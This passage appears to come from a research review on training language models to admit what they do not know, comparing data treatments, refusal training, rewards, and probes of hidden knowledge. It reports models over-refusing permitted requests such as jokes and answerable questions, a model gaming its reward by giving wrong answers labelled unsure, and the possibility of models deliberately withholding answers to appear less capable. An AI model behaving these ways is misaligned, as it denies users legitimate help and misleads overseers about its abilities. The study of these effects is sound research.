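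Dropping the unknown examples would leave the model right on roughly 43% of the questions and presumably wrong on nearly all the rest. Dropping and relabelling both protected the model from most of the harm of longer training, but relabelling also more than halved the number of wrong answers.

A test that counts only correct answers would rank the relabelled model below the original, so a developer who chooses by accuracy alone will pick the model that guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing and penalise admitting uncertainty. If only right answers earn a point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If each wrong answer also loses a point, as in *AA-Omniscience*, the original model scores −14.0 per hundred questions and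 the relabelled one +13.9.

### Removing unknown claims from longer responses

Chatbot training data mostly consist of longer responses that mix known and unknown claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four ways of keeping such responses within a model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on about 3,500 prompts and responses written by volunteers, altering the responses as follows:

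- FLAME replaces the human response to a factual question with one written by the untuned model, on the assumption that the model will draw on what it knows.
- UNIT-cut splits the human response into single claims and removes those the model is uncertain about. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, and it is the closest of the four to small-loss selection.
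- Evidence Rewrite checks the untuned model's own response against Wikipedia, and another model then writes a new response from the claims that pass.
- Recall Rewrite turns each factual claim in the human response into five questions and samples two answers to each from the untuned model. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Another model rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

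Becker and colleagues then asked each model to describe 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu collection, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and to write biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker judged the individual claims. "True share" is the percentage of judged claims that the evidence supported.

| Training | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: true share | WildHalu: true claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: true share | Biographies: true claims |
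|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 81.2% | 8,111 | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 7,842 | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 6,157 | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

UNIT-cut made the model more truthful. The number of false claims in the biographies fell by about a third, while the number of true claims barely changed. But the model didn't admit ignorance more often. It refused none of the 500 WildHalu prompts and only 3 of the biography prompts, although more than half of its biographical claims were false. FLAME didn't help at all, probably because it trains the model on responses the model wrote before fine-tuning, which contain errors that the model then repeats.

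Recall Rewrite had the highest true share on both tests, but it produced only about half as many true biographical claims as ordinary training. Its results look much better on FActScore, which averages the true share over all prompts and counts every refusal as 100% true, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised FActScore from 34.1% to 76.4%. Without the 252 refusals, the average for the biographies it wrote is about 52%. Becker and colleagues themselves say that the higher score reflects a more conservative policy, not better answers at equal coverage.

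The rise in the true share from 36.0% to 56.2% also depends partly on which people the model wrote about. For the 248 people whom both models described, ordinary training gave an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite gave 10.3 and 8.0, so the true share rose only from about 49% to 56%. About 8 points of the 20-point gain therefore came from writing more accurately, and the other 12 from declining the harder biographies.

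The model was usually right to decline a biography. In 224 of the 252 it declined, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims about the person were true. For example, the ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The refusals on WildHalu were less justified. In 8 of the 55, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true, including all 21 of its claims about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots.

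### Where the refusals came from

Recall Rewrite produced 3,467 training responses, and 302 of them were the refusal "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." The method therefore combines removing unknown claims with a form of relabelling. Becker and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the two effects.

One experiment cut refusals in the training data from 302 to 100 and left the other responses unchanged. The model's refusals fell from 55 to 32 on WildHalu and from 252 to 66 on biographies. The share of its claims that were true on biographies fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, so much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies depended on the refusal examples.

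In the other experiment, every training set had the same prompts, with 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses. The researchers varied only how many of the factual claims in those other responses were known to the untuned model.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: true share | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
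| 50% | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The model declined to write 214 biographies when the other responses in its training data contained only known claims, and 13 when half of those claims were unknown. The refusal examples were the same in both cases. Kang and colleagues' account would explain the difference. If a model responds to unfamiliar material by imitating its unfamiliar training examples, then unknown claims stated as fact train it to answer, which counteracts the 302 refusals. Without those claims, refusal is the main pattern it has learned for unfamiliar material.

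Leaving out unknown answers can help a model admit ignorance, but apparently only if the training data also include examples of admitting it. UNIT-cut, which removed uncertain claims and added no refusals, produced 3 refusals on biographies. Training on refusals produced 4 to 13 when the data also contained unknown claims, and more than 200 when those claims were removed.

The comparison is imperfect because UNIT-cut identifies unknown claims differently, and the average number of claims per response in the second experiment fell from 16.5 to 12.6 as the known share fell. That experiment also used only one model and one data set. Still, these complications can't easily explain a difference as large as 13 refusals versus 214.

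### Refusing the right questions

*UnknownBench*, a set of three tests, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which rest on a false premise or mention something invented. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of each. They report the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused, and the share of its refusals that were on unanswerable questions. The share of answerable questions that each model wrongly refused can be calculated from these figures.

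| Test | Unanswerable, refused: ordinary | Unanswerable, refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable, refused: ordinary | Answerable, refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. On the third test, it declined nearly half of the questions that had an answer. The share of questions it handled correctly fell by 1.8 points on the first test and rose by 3.8 and 2.6 on the others, so the model mostly became more likely to refuse and improved modestly at telling the two kinds of question apart. UNIT-cut refused somewhat more of the unanswerable questions than ordinary training on two tests and fewer on the test of invented concepts (37.7%).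 Questions about invented concepts also differ from questions about obscure but real facts. A model may recognize that a word is invented without being able to tell that it never learned Ada Brown's birthplace.

Some of the unnecessary refusals came from misplaced refusals in the training data, as happened with the random "I don't know" responses in TriviaQA. The rewriting model had replaced seven responses with refusals even though the method had removed nothing from them. One was the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza. It had also replaced responses to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" On a separate test of 541 instructions, the fine-tuned model refused 30, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

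A different problem arises when the untuned model is confidently wrong. One training prompt was a question about the source of some quoted song lyrics. The human response correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the untuned model attributed the lyrics to U2 in all ten sampled answers, so Recall Rewrite replaced the response with a refusal. That trains the model to say it doesn't know when it has a firm but mistaken belief, which would make it more truthful but not more honest under the definition used here.

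Refusal can also spread to subjects outside the training data. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions about simple factual relations using R-Tuning, which trains the model to decline questions it had got wrong. On new questions of the same type, the share it answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. It fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on a set of science questions. The reported scores imply that the model declined roughly half of the TriviaQA questions it had previously answered correctly. If it still knows those answers, much of its apparent candour is withholding. *UnknownBench* might not reveal this problem, because a model that refuses more questions overall also refuses more of the unanswerable ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also warns that models trained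 to abstain can refuse too much or still invent answers.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Training with rewards can set the point at which guessing stops being worthwhile. In one of their experiments, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

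which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. The model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar. When abstaining also cost 3 points, a guess could never do worse than abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed.

An and Xu used rewards to reduce the excessive refusals. Their method, FiSCoRe, samples ten answers to each training question and groups those with the same meaning. The model labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with that one, and for "unsure" otherwise. On TriviaQA, this model gave correct answers labelled "sure" to 61.7% of the questions, while the R-Tuning model answered 26.3% correctly. Without an additional reward for correct answers, the model learned to earn rewards by giving wrong answers that it could safely label "unsure", and it abstained on almost everything.

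*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. Later training may also explain some of the caution of finished chatbots. Becker and colleagues tested three successive public versions of OLMo 3 7B on the 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after ordinary fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences between responses, and 229 after training with rewards. Fine-tuning on easy material therefore does not necessarily determine how a released model behaves, since later stages can add refusals that the fine-tuning data lacked.

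### Keeping the answer and adding a warning

When a model knows most of an answer, refusing the whole question is a crude way to disclose a gap. Removing only the uncertain claims lets it give the rest of the answer, but makes responses less informative. Wu, Ni and colleagues measured this trade-off by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on long human-written answers full of obscure facts. As they went from using 10% of this data to all of it, the share of the model's biographical claims that were true fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they removed from the data the quarter of claims that the model was least certain about, its answers became more truthful but less helpful. Adding a data set chosen for its helpful responses increased helpfulness but reduced truthfulness.

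GPT-4o compared the answers for helpfulness and was told to ignore whether they were true. It could therefore reward invented detail, and some of the helpfulness lost by removing uncertain claims may have been invented detail. The rest would be correct information that users no longer received.

To keep the detail, the researchers left each training response intact and added a note at the end listing its uncertain claims. Models trained this way wrote answers about as truthful and helpful as those from ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers scored the notes, which were meant to warn users about mistakes, by averaging the percentage of false claims listed and the percentage of true claims left out. A note that listed claims at random would score 50%.

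The models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. A model could score 54.5%, for example, by listing 30% of its false claims and 21% of its true ones, which would be of little use to a reader. Much of the weakness comes from the uncertainty measure used to write the training notes. Using that measure directly to flag false claims scored only about 62%, even with the best possible cutoff.

Wu, Ni and colleagues call this score "honesty", but it tests whether the notes match the facts. A second score, which is closer to honesty as defined here, tests whether the notes match the model's own measured uncertainty. The models scored between 59% and 72% on it when the training mix included the obscure-facts data. So they had learned to report their uncertainty to some extent, but that uncertainty poorly predicted what was false.

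Another option is to leave the model's answers unchanged and calculate a warning from its probabilities or from how much its repeated answers vary. This works only if such confidence scores remain reliable after fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested 12 of them on six models, each fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics. Across the 216 combinations, the scores became worse at separating good outputs from poor ones in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). Whether a score would improve or worsen could not be predicted from the untuned model.

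On questions about common misconceptions, fine-tuning made confidence scores worse at identifying correct answers in 35 of 72 cases, though many had been close to chance beforehand. One cause was that confidence could rise simply because an output resembled the training data. These models had ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the results whether leaving out hard material would prevent the decline. A developer who relies on confidence scores would have to test them again after fine-tuning.

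### Deleting a mistake or marking it

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that trains a model either to leave out what it doesn't know or to say that it is unsure, depending on the task. The untuned model responds to each training prompt, and a larger model with access to a reference answer looks for errors. In mathematics, medicine and programming, where later steps depend on earlier ones, HALT cuts the response at the first error and adds "Unsure from here". In biographies, where the facts are independent, it deletes the wrong facts and joins the rest, adding the marker only when no correct fact remains.

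HALT identifies errors by comparing the model's responses with a reference answer, so it can remove a mistake that the model finds easy, which small-loss selection would keep. It also lets trainers adjust how cautious the model becomes. HALT samples several responses to each prompt, and building the training response from a less accurate sample teaches the model to attempt less.

With a cautious setting, HALT raised the average correctness of Llama 3 70B's statements and reasoning steps across the four subjects from 51% to 87%. Completeness, the number of correct pieces relative to a full answer, was only 25%, which is 53% of the level ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

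Shorter answers don't account for all of the improvement. The researchers also trained on responses trimmed at random to the same average length. For biographies, they combined correctness and completeness into one score, measuring completeness against what the untuned model could get right. On this score, where 1 is perfect, HALT got 0.68 and random trimming got 0.26.

A mathematical solution that ends in "Unsure from here" shows the reader that something is missing, but a biography with a fact deleted does not. In one training example, about Saint Daniel the Stylite, the cautious version gives only the date of his death. A less cautious version adds his approximate birth year, the fact that he was a Christian saint, and his feast day. Neither version marks where facts were left out. The prompt tells the model to list only facts it is certain about, so someone who wrote that prompt could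 interpret a gap as uncertainty, but someone who saw only the biography could not.

A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful steps and labels them "Uncertain". In the three subjects where the researchers tried it, the unlabelled steps were about as accurate as in the standard version, and the whole response was about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't try it on biographies, because a model could add uncertain statements about a person without limit. The results depended on checking the training responses against reference answers. Wu, Ni and colleagues didn't do this for their appended notes, which may be why the HALT labels were more informative than the notes, although the tasks also differed.

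The table applies these treatments to the Ada Brown sentence, supposing that the model knows her birth year but not her birthplace.

| Treatment of the unknown birthplace | Training response | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole example | None | Nothing about Ada Brown |
| Cut the claim | "Ada Brown was born in 1931." | Leaving the birthplace out |
| Replace it with an admission | "Ada Brown was born in 1931. I don't know where." | Saying what is missing |
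| Keep it with a label | "Ada Brown was born in 1931 in Hubbard County (uncertain)." | Stating the claim with a warning |

Dropping or cutting unknown answers from the training data teaches a model to leave out what it doesn't know. Adding admissions of ignorance or labels of uncertainty teaches it to tell the reader what it doesn't know, provided that they match the model's actual knowledge. Leaving out a fact may do little harm in a short biography, but practising this doesn't prepare the model for a direct question about the person's birthplace when it doesn't know the answer.

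## Telling lost ability from ability that is present but not shown

A single wrong or missing answer doesn't show why a fine-tuned model failed to give it correctly. If a model fails to give Ada Brown's birthplace, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and then lost it when later training changed the weights. It may still hold the fact but not produce it in an ordinary answer. Or it may be able to produce the fact but withhold it for some purpose, such as appearing less capable than it is.

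A model that never learned the birthplace, or has lost it, is honest if it says it doesn't know instead of guessing. A model that deliberately withholds the birthplace is dishonest if it claims not to know, but not if it openly declines to answer. It is harder to judge a model that has the knowledge but fails to express it. If the model says "I don't know" but names the right county when the user rewords the question, it has made a false statement about itself, whatever the cause. If only a classifier reading the model's internal states can find the answer, "I don't know" may be a fair report of what the model can say.

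Leaving material out of training doesn't by itself teach a model to withhold answers deliberately. To do that, the model would need to have the answer, recognise when to hide it, and have a reason to hide it, such as earlier training that rewarded hiding. Masking a token provides none of these, but it also doesn't remove any existing tendency to hide answers. Training on refusals is more likely to cause withholding, as An and Xu's results on TriviaQA suggest, though as an overgeneralised habit rather than a deliberate strategy.

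### Six tests and their limits

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | The model can produce the right answer | That the answer is absent, if it never appears, or that it wasn't a lucky guess, if it does |
| Put solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting) | The plain question hid part of the ability | Whether the examples revealed the ability or taught it |
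| Train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states | Information about the right answer is present | Whether the model can use that information |
| Retrain briefly on part of the missing material and test the rest | The untested part survived, if it returns quickly | Why recovery is slow, if it is slow |
| Break accuracy down by rarity and difficulty | Weakness confined to certain kinds of question | Whether the model lacks those answers or fails to express them |
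| Compare the model's own reports with its results | Whether it warns users about its gaps | Whether it still holds the missing answers |

None of these tests identifies a motive. To look for deliberate withholding, a researcher has to ask the same questions both when the model has a reason to hide the answer and when it doesn't. If the model fails to give the right answers only when it has such a reason, that is evidence of withholding.

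The retraining test works best on facts that can't be inferred from one another. Retraining a model on half of a set of birthplaces can't teach it the other half, so if both halves come back, the half it wasn't retrained on must still have been in the model. With a skill such as multiplication, the retraining might teach the skill again.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps of starting a second task. The researchers then retrained the model for one epoch on half of the first task's data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that it hadn't lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that measuring accuracy at a single moment doesn't show whether knowledge is erased or hidden. Kaplan and colleagues measure forgetting by counting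 wrong answers to questions a model used to get right, which includes both cases.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured unexpressed knowledge, which they call hidden knowledge, in three models with seven to nine billion weights. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

*K* = number of pairs ranked correctly / number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer

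They calculated *K* from several scores. Two used the probability that the model would write the answer, and another used the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last came from a probe, which used the model's internal state after the question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer was right. If *K* is higher with the probe than with any score based on the model's output probabilities, the model has knowledge that it doesn't express.

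One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Two of the six candidate answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer ordered three pairs correctly, ranking by the probability of "True" ordered five correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

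The researchers tested the models on about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These are relative differences, so 40% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, not that the models hide 40% of what they know.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. Someone relying on repeated sampling alone would have concluded that the model lacked these facts. Nothing obvious in the probe's training would have led it to favour such improbable answers, because the right answers it was trained on were ones the models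 gave readily.

This unexpressed knowledge was hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but a user would have to know the answer already to do that. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so a different prompt might have drawn out some of the facts that the samples missed.

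Larger models may store nearly all the facts that such tests cover. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many of their errors were failures of recall, especially on rare facts and on questions that reversed the usual direction of a fact. The models recalled some of the facts when they could reason before answering. A model that does badly on rare birthplaces may therefore have learned many of them, so a breakdown by rarity needs to be paired with a test of recall.

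*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by giving the model the first token of the right answer and having it write the rest. A model given "Hub" might write "Hubbard" only because few counties begin that way. The paper therefore compares the right opening with wrong openings for answers of the same type and similar probability.

All of these models had ordinary training, so models often have knowledge they don't express even when nobody has removed the hard material. An experiment on small-loss selection has to measure this unexpressed knowledge both before and after fine-tuning.

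### Hard problems thin out in self-training

In self-training, a model writes solutions to problems, a program keeps the correct ones, and the developer trains the model on them. Problems the model can't solve add nothing to the training data, so hard material drops out much as it does when examples are selected by loss.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines MetaMathQA, a set of solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote to competition mathematics problems. MetaMathQA's makers collected the same number of attempts for each problem and discarded the wrong ones, which left no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest level accounted for the largest share of the original problems but only 10.5% of the new solutions.

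More attempts can fill much of this gap. DeepSeekMath 7B, a small mathematics model, solved 90% of a sample of test problems at least once when given over 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues used it to build three training sets of about 590,000 solutions each, then trained Llama 3 8B on them.

| How they collected solutions | Competition problems (MATH) | School problems (GSM8K) | Average of six tests |
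|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts per problem | 39.7% | 81.7% | 35.2% |
| Same number of correct solutions per problem | 45.3% | 82.5% | 38.7% |
| More correct solutions for harder problems | 46.6% | 81.1% | 39.7% |

The correction helped most on difficult tests. Models already strong in mathematics gained only about a point on average. Adding a single solution for each missing hard problem also did little, so models seem to need repeated practice on hard problems. Generating enough solutions took about 150 million attempts.

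*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learned from their own solutions over four rounds. "Tail narrowing" is the gradual disappearance of rare and difficult examples from the training data. The models' solutions were shorter and had lower perplexity than the original solutions, and fewer of them were for hard problems. Each round started from the original pretrained weights, so the narrowing carried over through the data rather than through accumulated damage to the weights.

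The table shows the share of training problems the models solved while generating data, and their average accuracy afterwards on three tests of the kinds of problems they had trained on.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: problems solved | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: problems solved | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | – | 21.0% | – | 28.3% |
| Self-training, 8 attempts per problem | 52.6% | 21.5% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
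| Up to 128 extra attempts at hard problems | 80.7% | 23.8% | 85.1% | 28.3% |
| Full solution as a hint | 99.9% | 24.3% | 99.7% | 29.1% |
| Partial solution as a hint | 82.0% | 25.9% | 86.7% | 31.2% |

For Mistral, plain self-training was worse than training on the original solutions. The best correction was to give the model the opening steps of a known solution and let it finish. The model solved fewer training problems this way than when it was given the full solution, but its accuracy ended up higher. One likely reason is that models shown a full solution tended to skip steps when they wrote their own. Giving only the opening steps also took about a quarter as many attempts as the 128-attempt method.

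### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Self-training can sharpen a model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve without increasing how many it can solve. Researchers look for this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) put Gemma 3 4B through three rounds of self-training. On logic puzzles, its success rate with one attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. Its success rate with 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%, so there was no measured loss of ability.

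Reinforcement learning has produced more varied results. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found that a model solved no new test problems after such training. But *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained models to write checkable specifications for programs, reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes the same disagreement across earlier studies, and notes reports that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

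The clearest example of a hidden loss comes from Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers could see exactly which ones a model stopped finding. Between steps 50 and 275 of reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model changed as follows:

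| Measure | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one attempt | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Problems solved within 256 attempts | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts | 33.7% | 11.1% |

A developer who looked only at single attempts would see a large improvement and miss the problems that the model no longer solved.

Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to produce the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. They supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and left the remaining arithmetic to the model. This raised the rate at which it completed a solution of the chosen kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. They also tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. Given these openings, the step-275 model completed a solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model.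 So for those openings, the model could still do the arithmetic but no longer began it.

The model had solved 33 problems at step 50 that it did not solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. For 32 of these, the researchers inserted a workable opening into one of the model's failed attempts, and the model then reached a solution 17.6% of the time, compared with about 4.4% if the remaining steps were picked at random. This shows that some of the ability had survived, but not that the model could solve the problems alone, because the opening gives away part of the solution.

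Masking hard tokens might leave a similar pattern in factual text, though nobody appears to have tested this. For example, a model trained with "Hubbard" masked might continue well from a correct opening that it would rarely produce itself.

The loss in Countdown was partly reversible. Blending some of the later layers of the step-275 model with their step-50 weights raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering single-attempt accuracy. More varied training data also helped. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a related model on worked solutions, and it found 47.1% of all solutions when trained on one per problem and 76.6% when trained on eight.

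Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had a small Qwen model write five solutions to each programming problem, showing it its earlier attempts and asking for a different one each time. They then trained the model on all five as if it had written each independently, without checking whether any were correct. On three tests, this raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 points, but lowered the share it solved in a single attempt by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Training on independently written solutions changed the 100-attempt share by −3.4 to +1.8 points.

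The original model failed all 200 attempts at each of 600 problems. After retraining without outside answers, the model solved 244 of them, so the original must already have had much of what it needed. Failing a problem 200 times is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve it.

### Taking a whole subject out of the loss

Self-training reduces the number of hard examples but leaves related easy ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a subject much more thoroughly. They pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, using a classifier to identify medical tokens. In one version they masked these tokens, and in another they also replaced them with a placeholder so the model never saw them.

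Replacing medical tokens left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping whole medical documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. After further training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about as well as it did on subjects outside biology and medicine. An ability can therefore depend heavily on whether the loss includes a particular set of tokens.

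The researchers used retraining to check whether the ability was really missing. For comparison, they applied an "unlearning" method, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, to an ordinary model. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. The masked model needed about 3 times as much as the unlearned model, and the model trained with placeholders needed about 13 times as much. Masking may have been easier to undo than replacement because a model can still learn something about masked words by reading them as context for other words.

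Lacking medical knowledge did not make the filtered models honest about it. After ordinary chat training, some gave fluent but false medical answers, and others produced nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions. On new medical questions, the placeholder model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals on other questions. The masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

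This suggests that a model can learn to flag a whole subject it has hardly seen. But probes on the filtered models could not reliably distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so the models represented differences within the missing subject poorly internally. Rare birthplaces are even harder to flag, because they are scattered through otherwise familiar biographies.

We can learn little from these experiments about how much a model loses when a developer masks hard tokens in fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford chose tokens by subject, so they removed easy medical words along with hard ones, and they did so throughout pretraining. Small-loss selection keeps the easy words, and the model has already learned from pretraining by the time fine-tuning starts. Masking tokens in fine-tuning can stop the model from learning a new fact, but doesn't by itself erase one it already knows.

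### What low-loss training does to confidence

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model by small-loss selection and then compared what it said about its own limits with tests of what it still knew. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They sorted training questions into known and unknown by repeatedly sampling a model's answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

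The model's calibration was worse when its training set contained more known questions. With only known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept climbing. On questions unlike the training data, average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. With only unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. Confidence also separated familiar from unfamiliar material better after this training, scoring 0.85, compared with 0.77 after training on known questions (0.5 is chance).

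The known questions are much like those that small-loss selection would keep. Once a model had been briefly trained on the answer format, Wang and colleagues could use loss to identify the questions it knew, with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and 84% on open-ended ones. Training only on facts a model already knows may therefore protect its accuracy, as Kaplan and colleagues found, but make its probabilities less useful as a warning.

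This makes it less likely that masking hard tokens would preserve calibration. The easy answers stay in the loss, so training keeps pushing their probabilities towards 1. The resulting overconfidence could spread to other questions.

Deleting known examples is not a reliable remedy, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues got better results by keeping every example and discouraging excessive confidence only where the loss was low. On a set of science questions, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11.2 to 2.5 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Discouraging confidence on the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered accuracy on the tasks they compared.

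The study measured probabilities, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and didn't test whether a model says "I don't know". It also didn't match how far each kind of training moved the weights. Examples the model already knows produce smaller weight updates, so some of the differences could come from how much the weights changed rather than from what the model learned.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

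A direct test could use biographies of obscure real people and of invented ones. The real people would supply facts that the model knows to different degrees, and the invented people would supply facts that it can't know before training. The researcher would fine-tune copies of one model in these ways:

| Version | Tokens in the loss | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | Large |
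| Ordinary, small change | All | Matched to the masked version |
| Masked | Only those with perplexity up to 2.5 | Small |
| Masked, large change | Only those with perplexity up to 2.5 | Matched to the ordinary version |
| Random mask | The same share, chosen at random | Matched to the masked version |
| Hard claims removed | All tokens of the remaining claims | Matched to the masked version |
| Masked, with admissions | As in the masked version, plus examples of "I don't know" | Matched to the masked version |

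The "ordinary, small change" version is the essential control because masking hard tokens changes the weights very little, and a masked model might keep admitting ignorance for that reason alone. If the control admits ignorance as often as the masked model, the choice of tokens made no difference. The researcher could adjust the learning rate so that both versions' weights change by the same amount. Changes of equal size can still have different effects, so it would be wise to check that the models' predictions on unrelated text have also shifted by similar amounts.

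The test questions should cover facts that stayed in the loss, facts that the mask removed, equally obscure facts absent from training, and invented people absent from training. For each question, the researcher would record an ordinary answer, 100 sampled answers, an answer given after solved examples, a four-option multiple-choice answer, and the model's stated confidence. The researcher would then briefly retrain each version on half of the facts that had disappeared and test it on the other half.

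Together, these results would separate most of the explanations for a missing answer. If a model chooses at chance among the four options both before and after fine-tuning, it probably never learned the fact. If it chose well before but not after, and brief retraining on other facts doesn't help, the fact is probably lost. If it still chooses well but rarely gives the answer unprompted, it knows the fact but doesn't show it. To check whether the model is deliberately withholding answers, the researcher would repeat the questions with and without a stated reason to hide them.

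Suppose a masked model gets 400 of 1,000 four-option questions right. If it picks at random whenever it can't recognise the answer, it can recognise about 200 answers, because random picks would get a quarter of the other 800 right. Suppose that, without the options, it answers 50 of the same questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 900. It answered only 100 questions, so it replied "I don't know" to at least 100 of the 200 whose answers it could recognise.

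That estimate depends on the wrong options being plausible. A model that could always rule out two of the four options would get about 500 questions right by guessing, without knowing any of the answers. The researcher should therefore take the wrong options from the original model's own mistakes and give every version of the model the same set.
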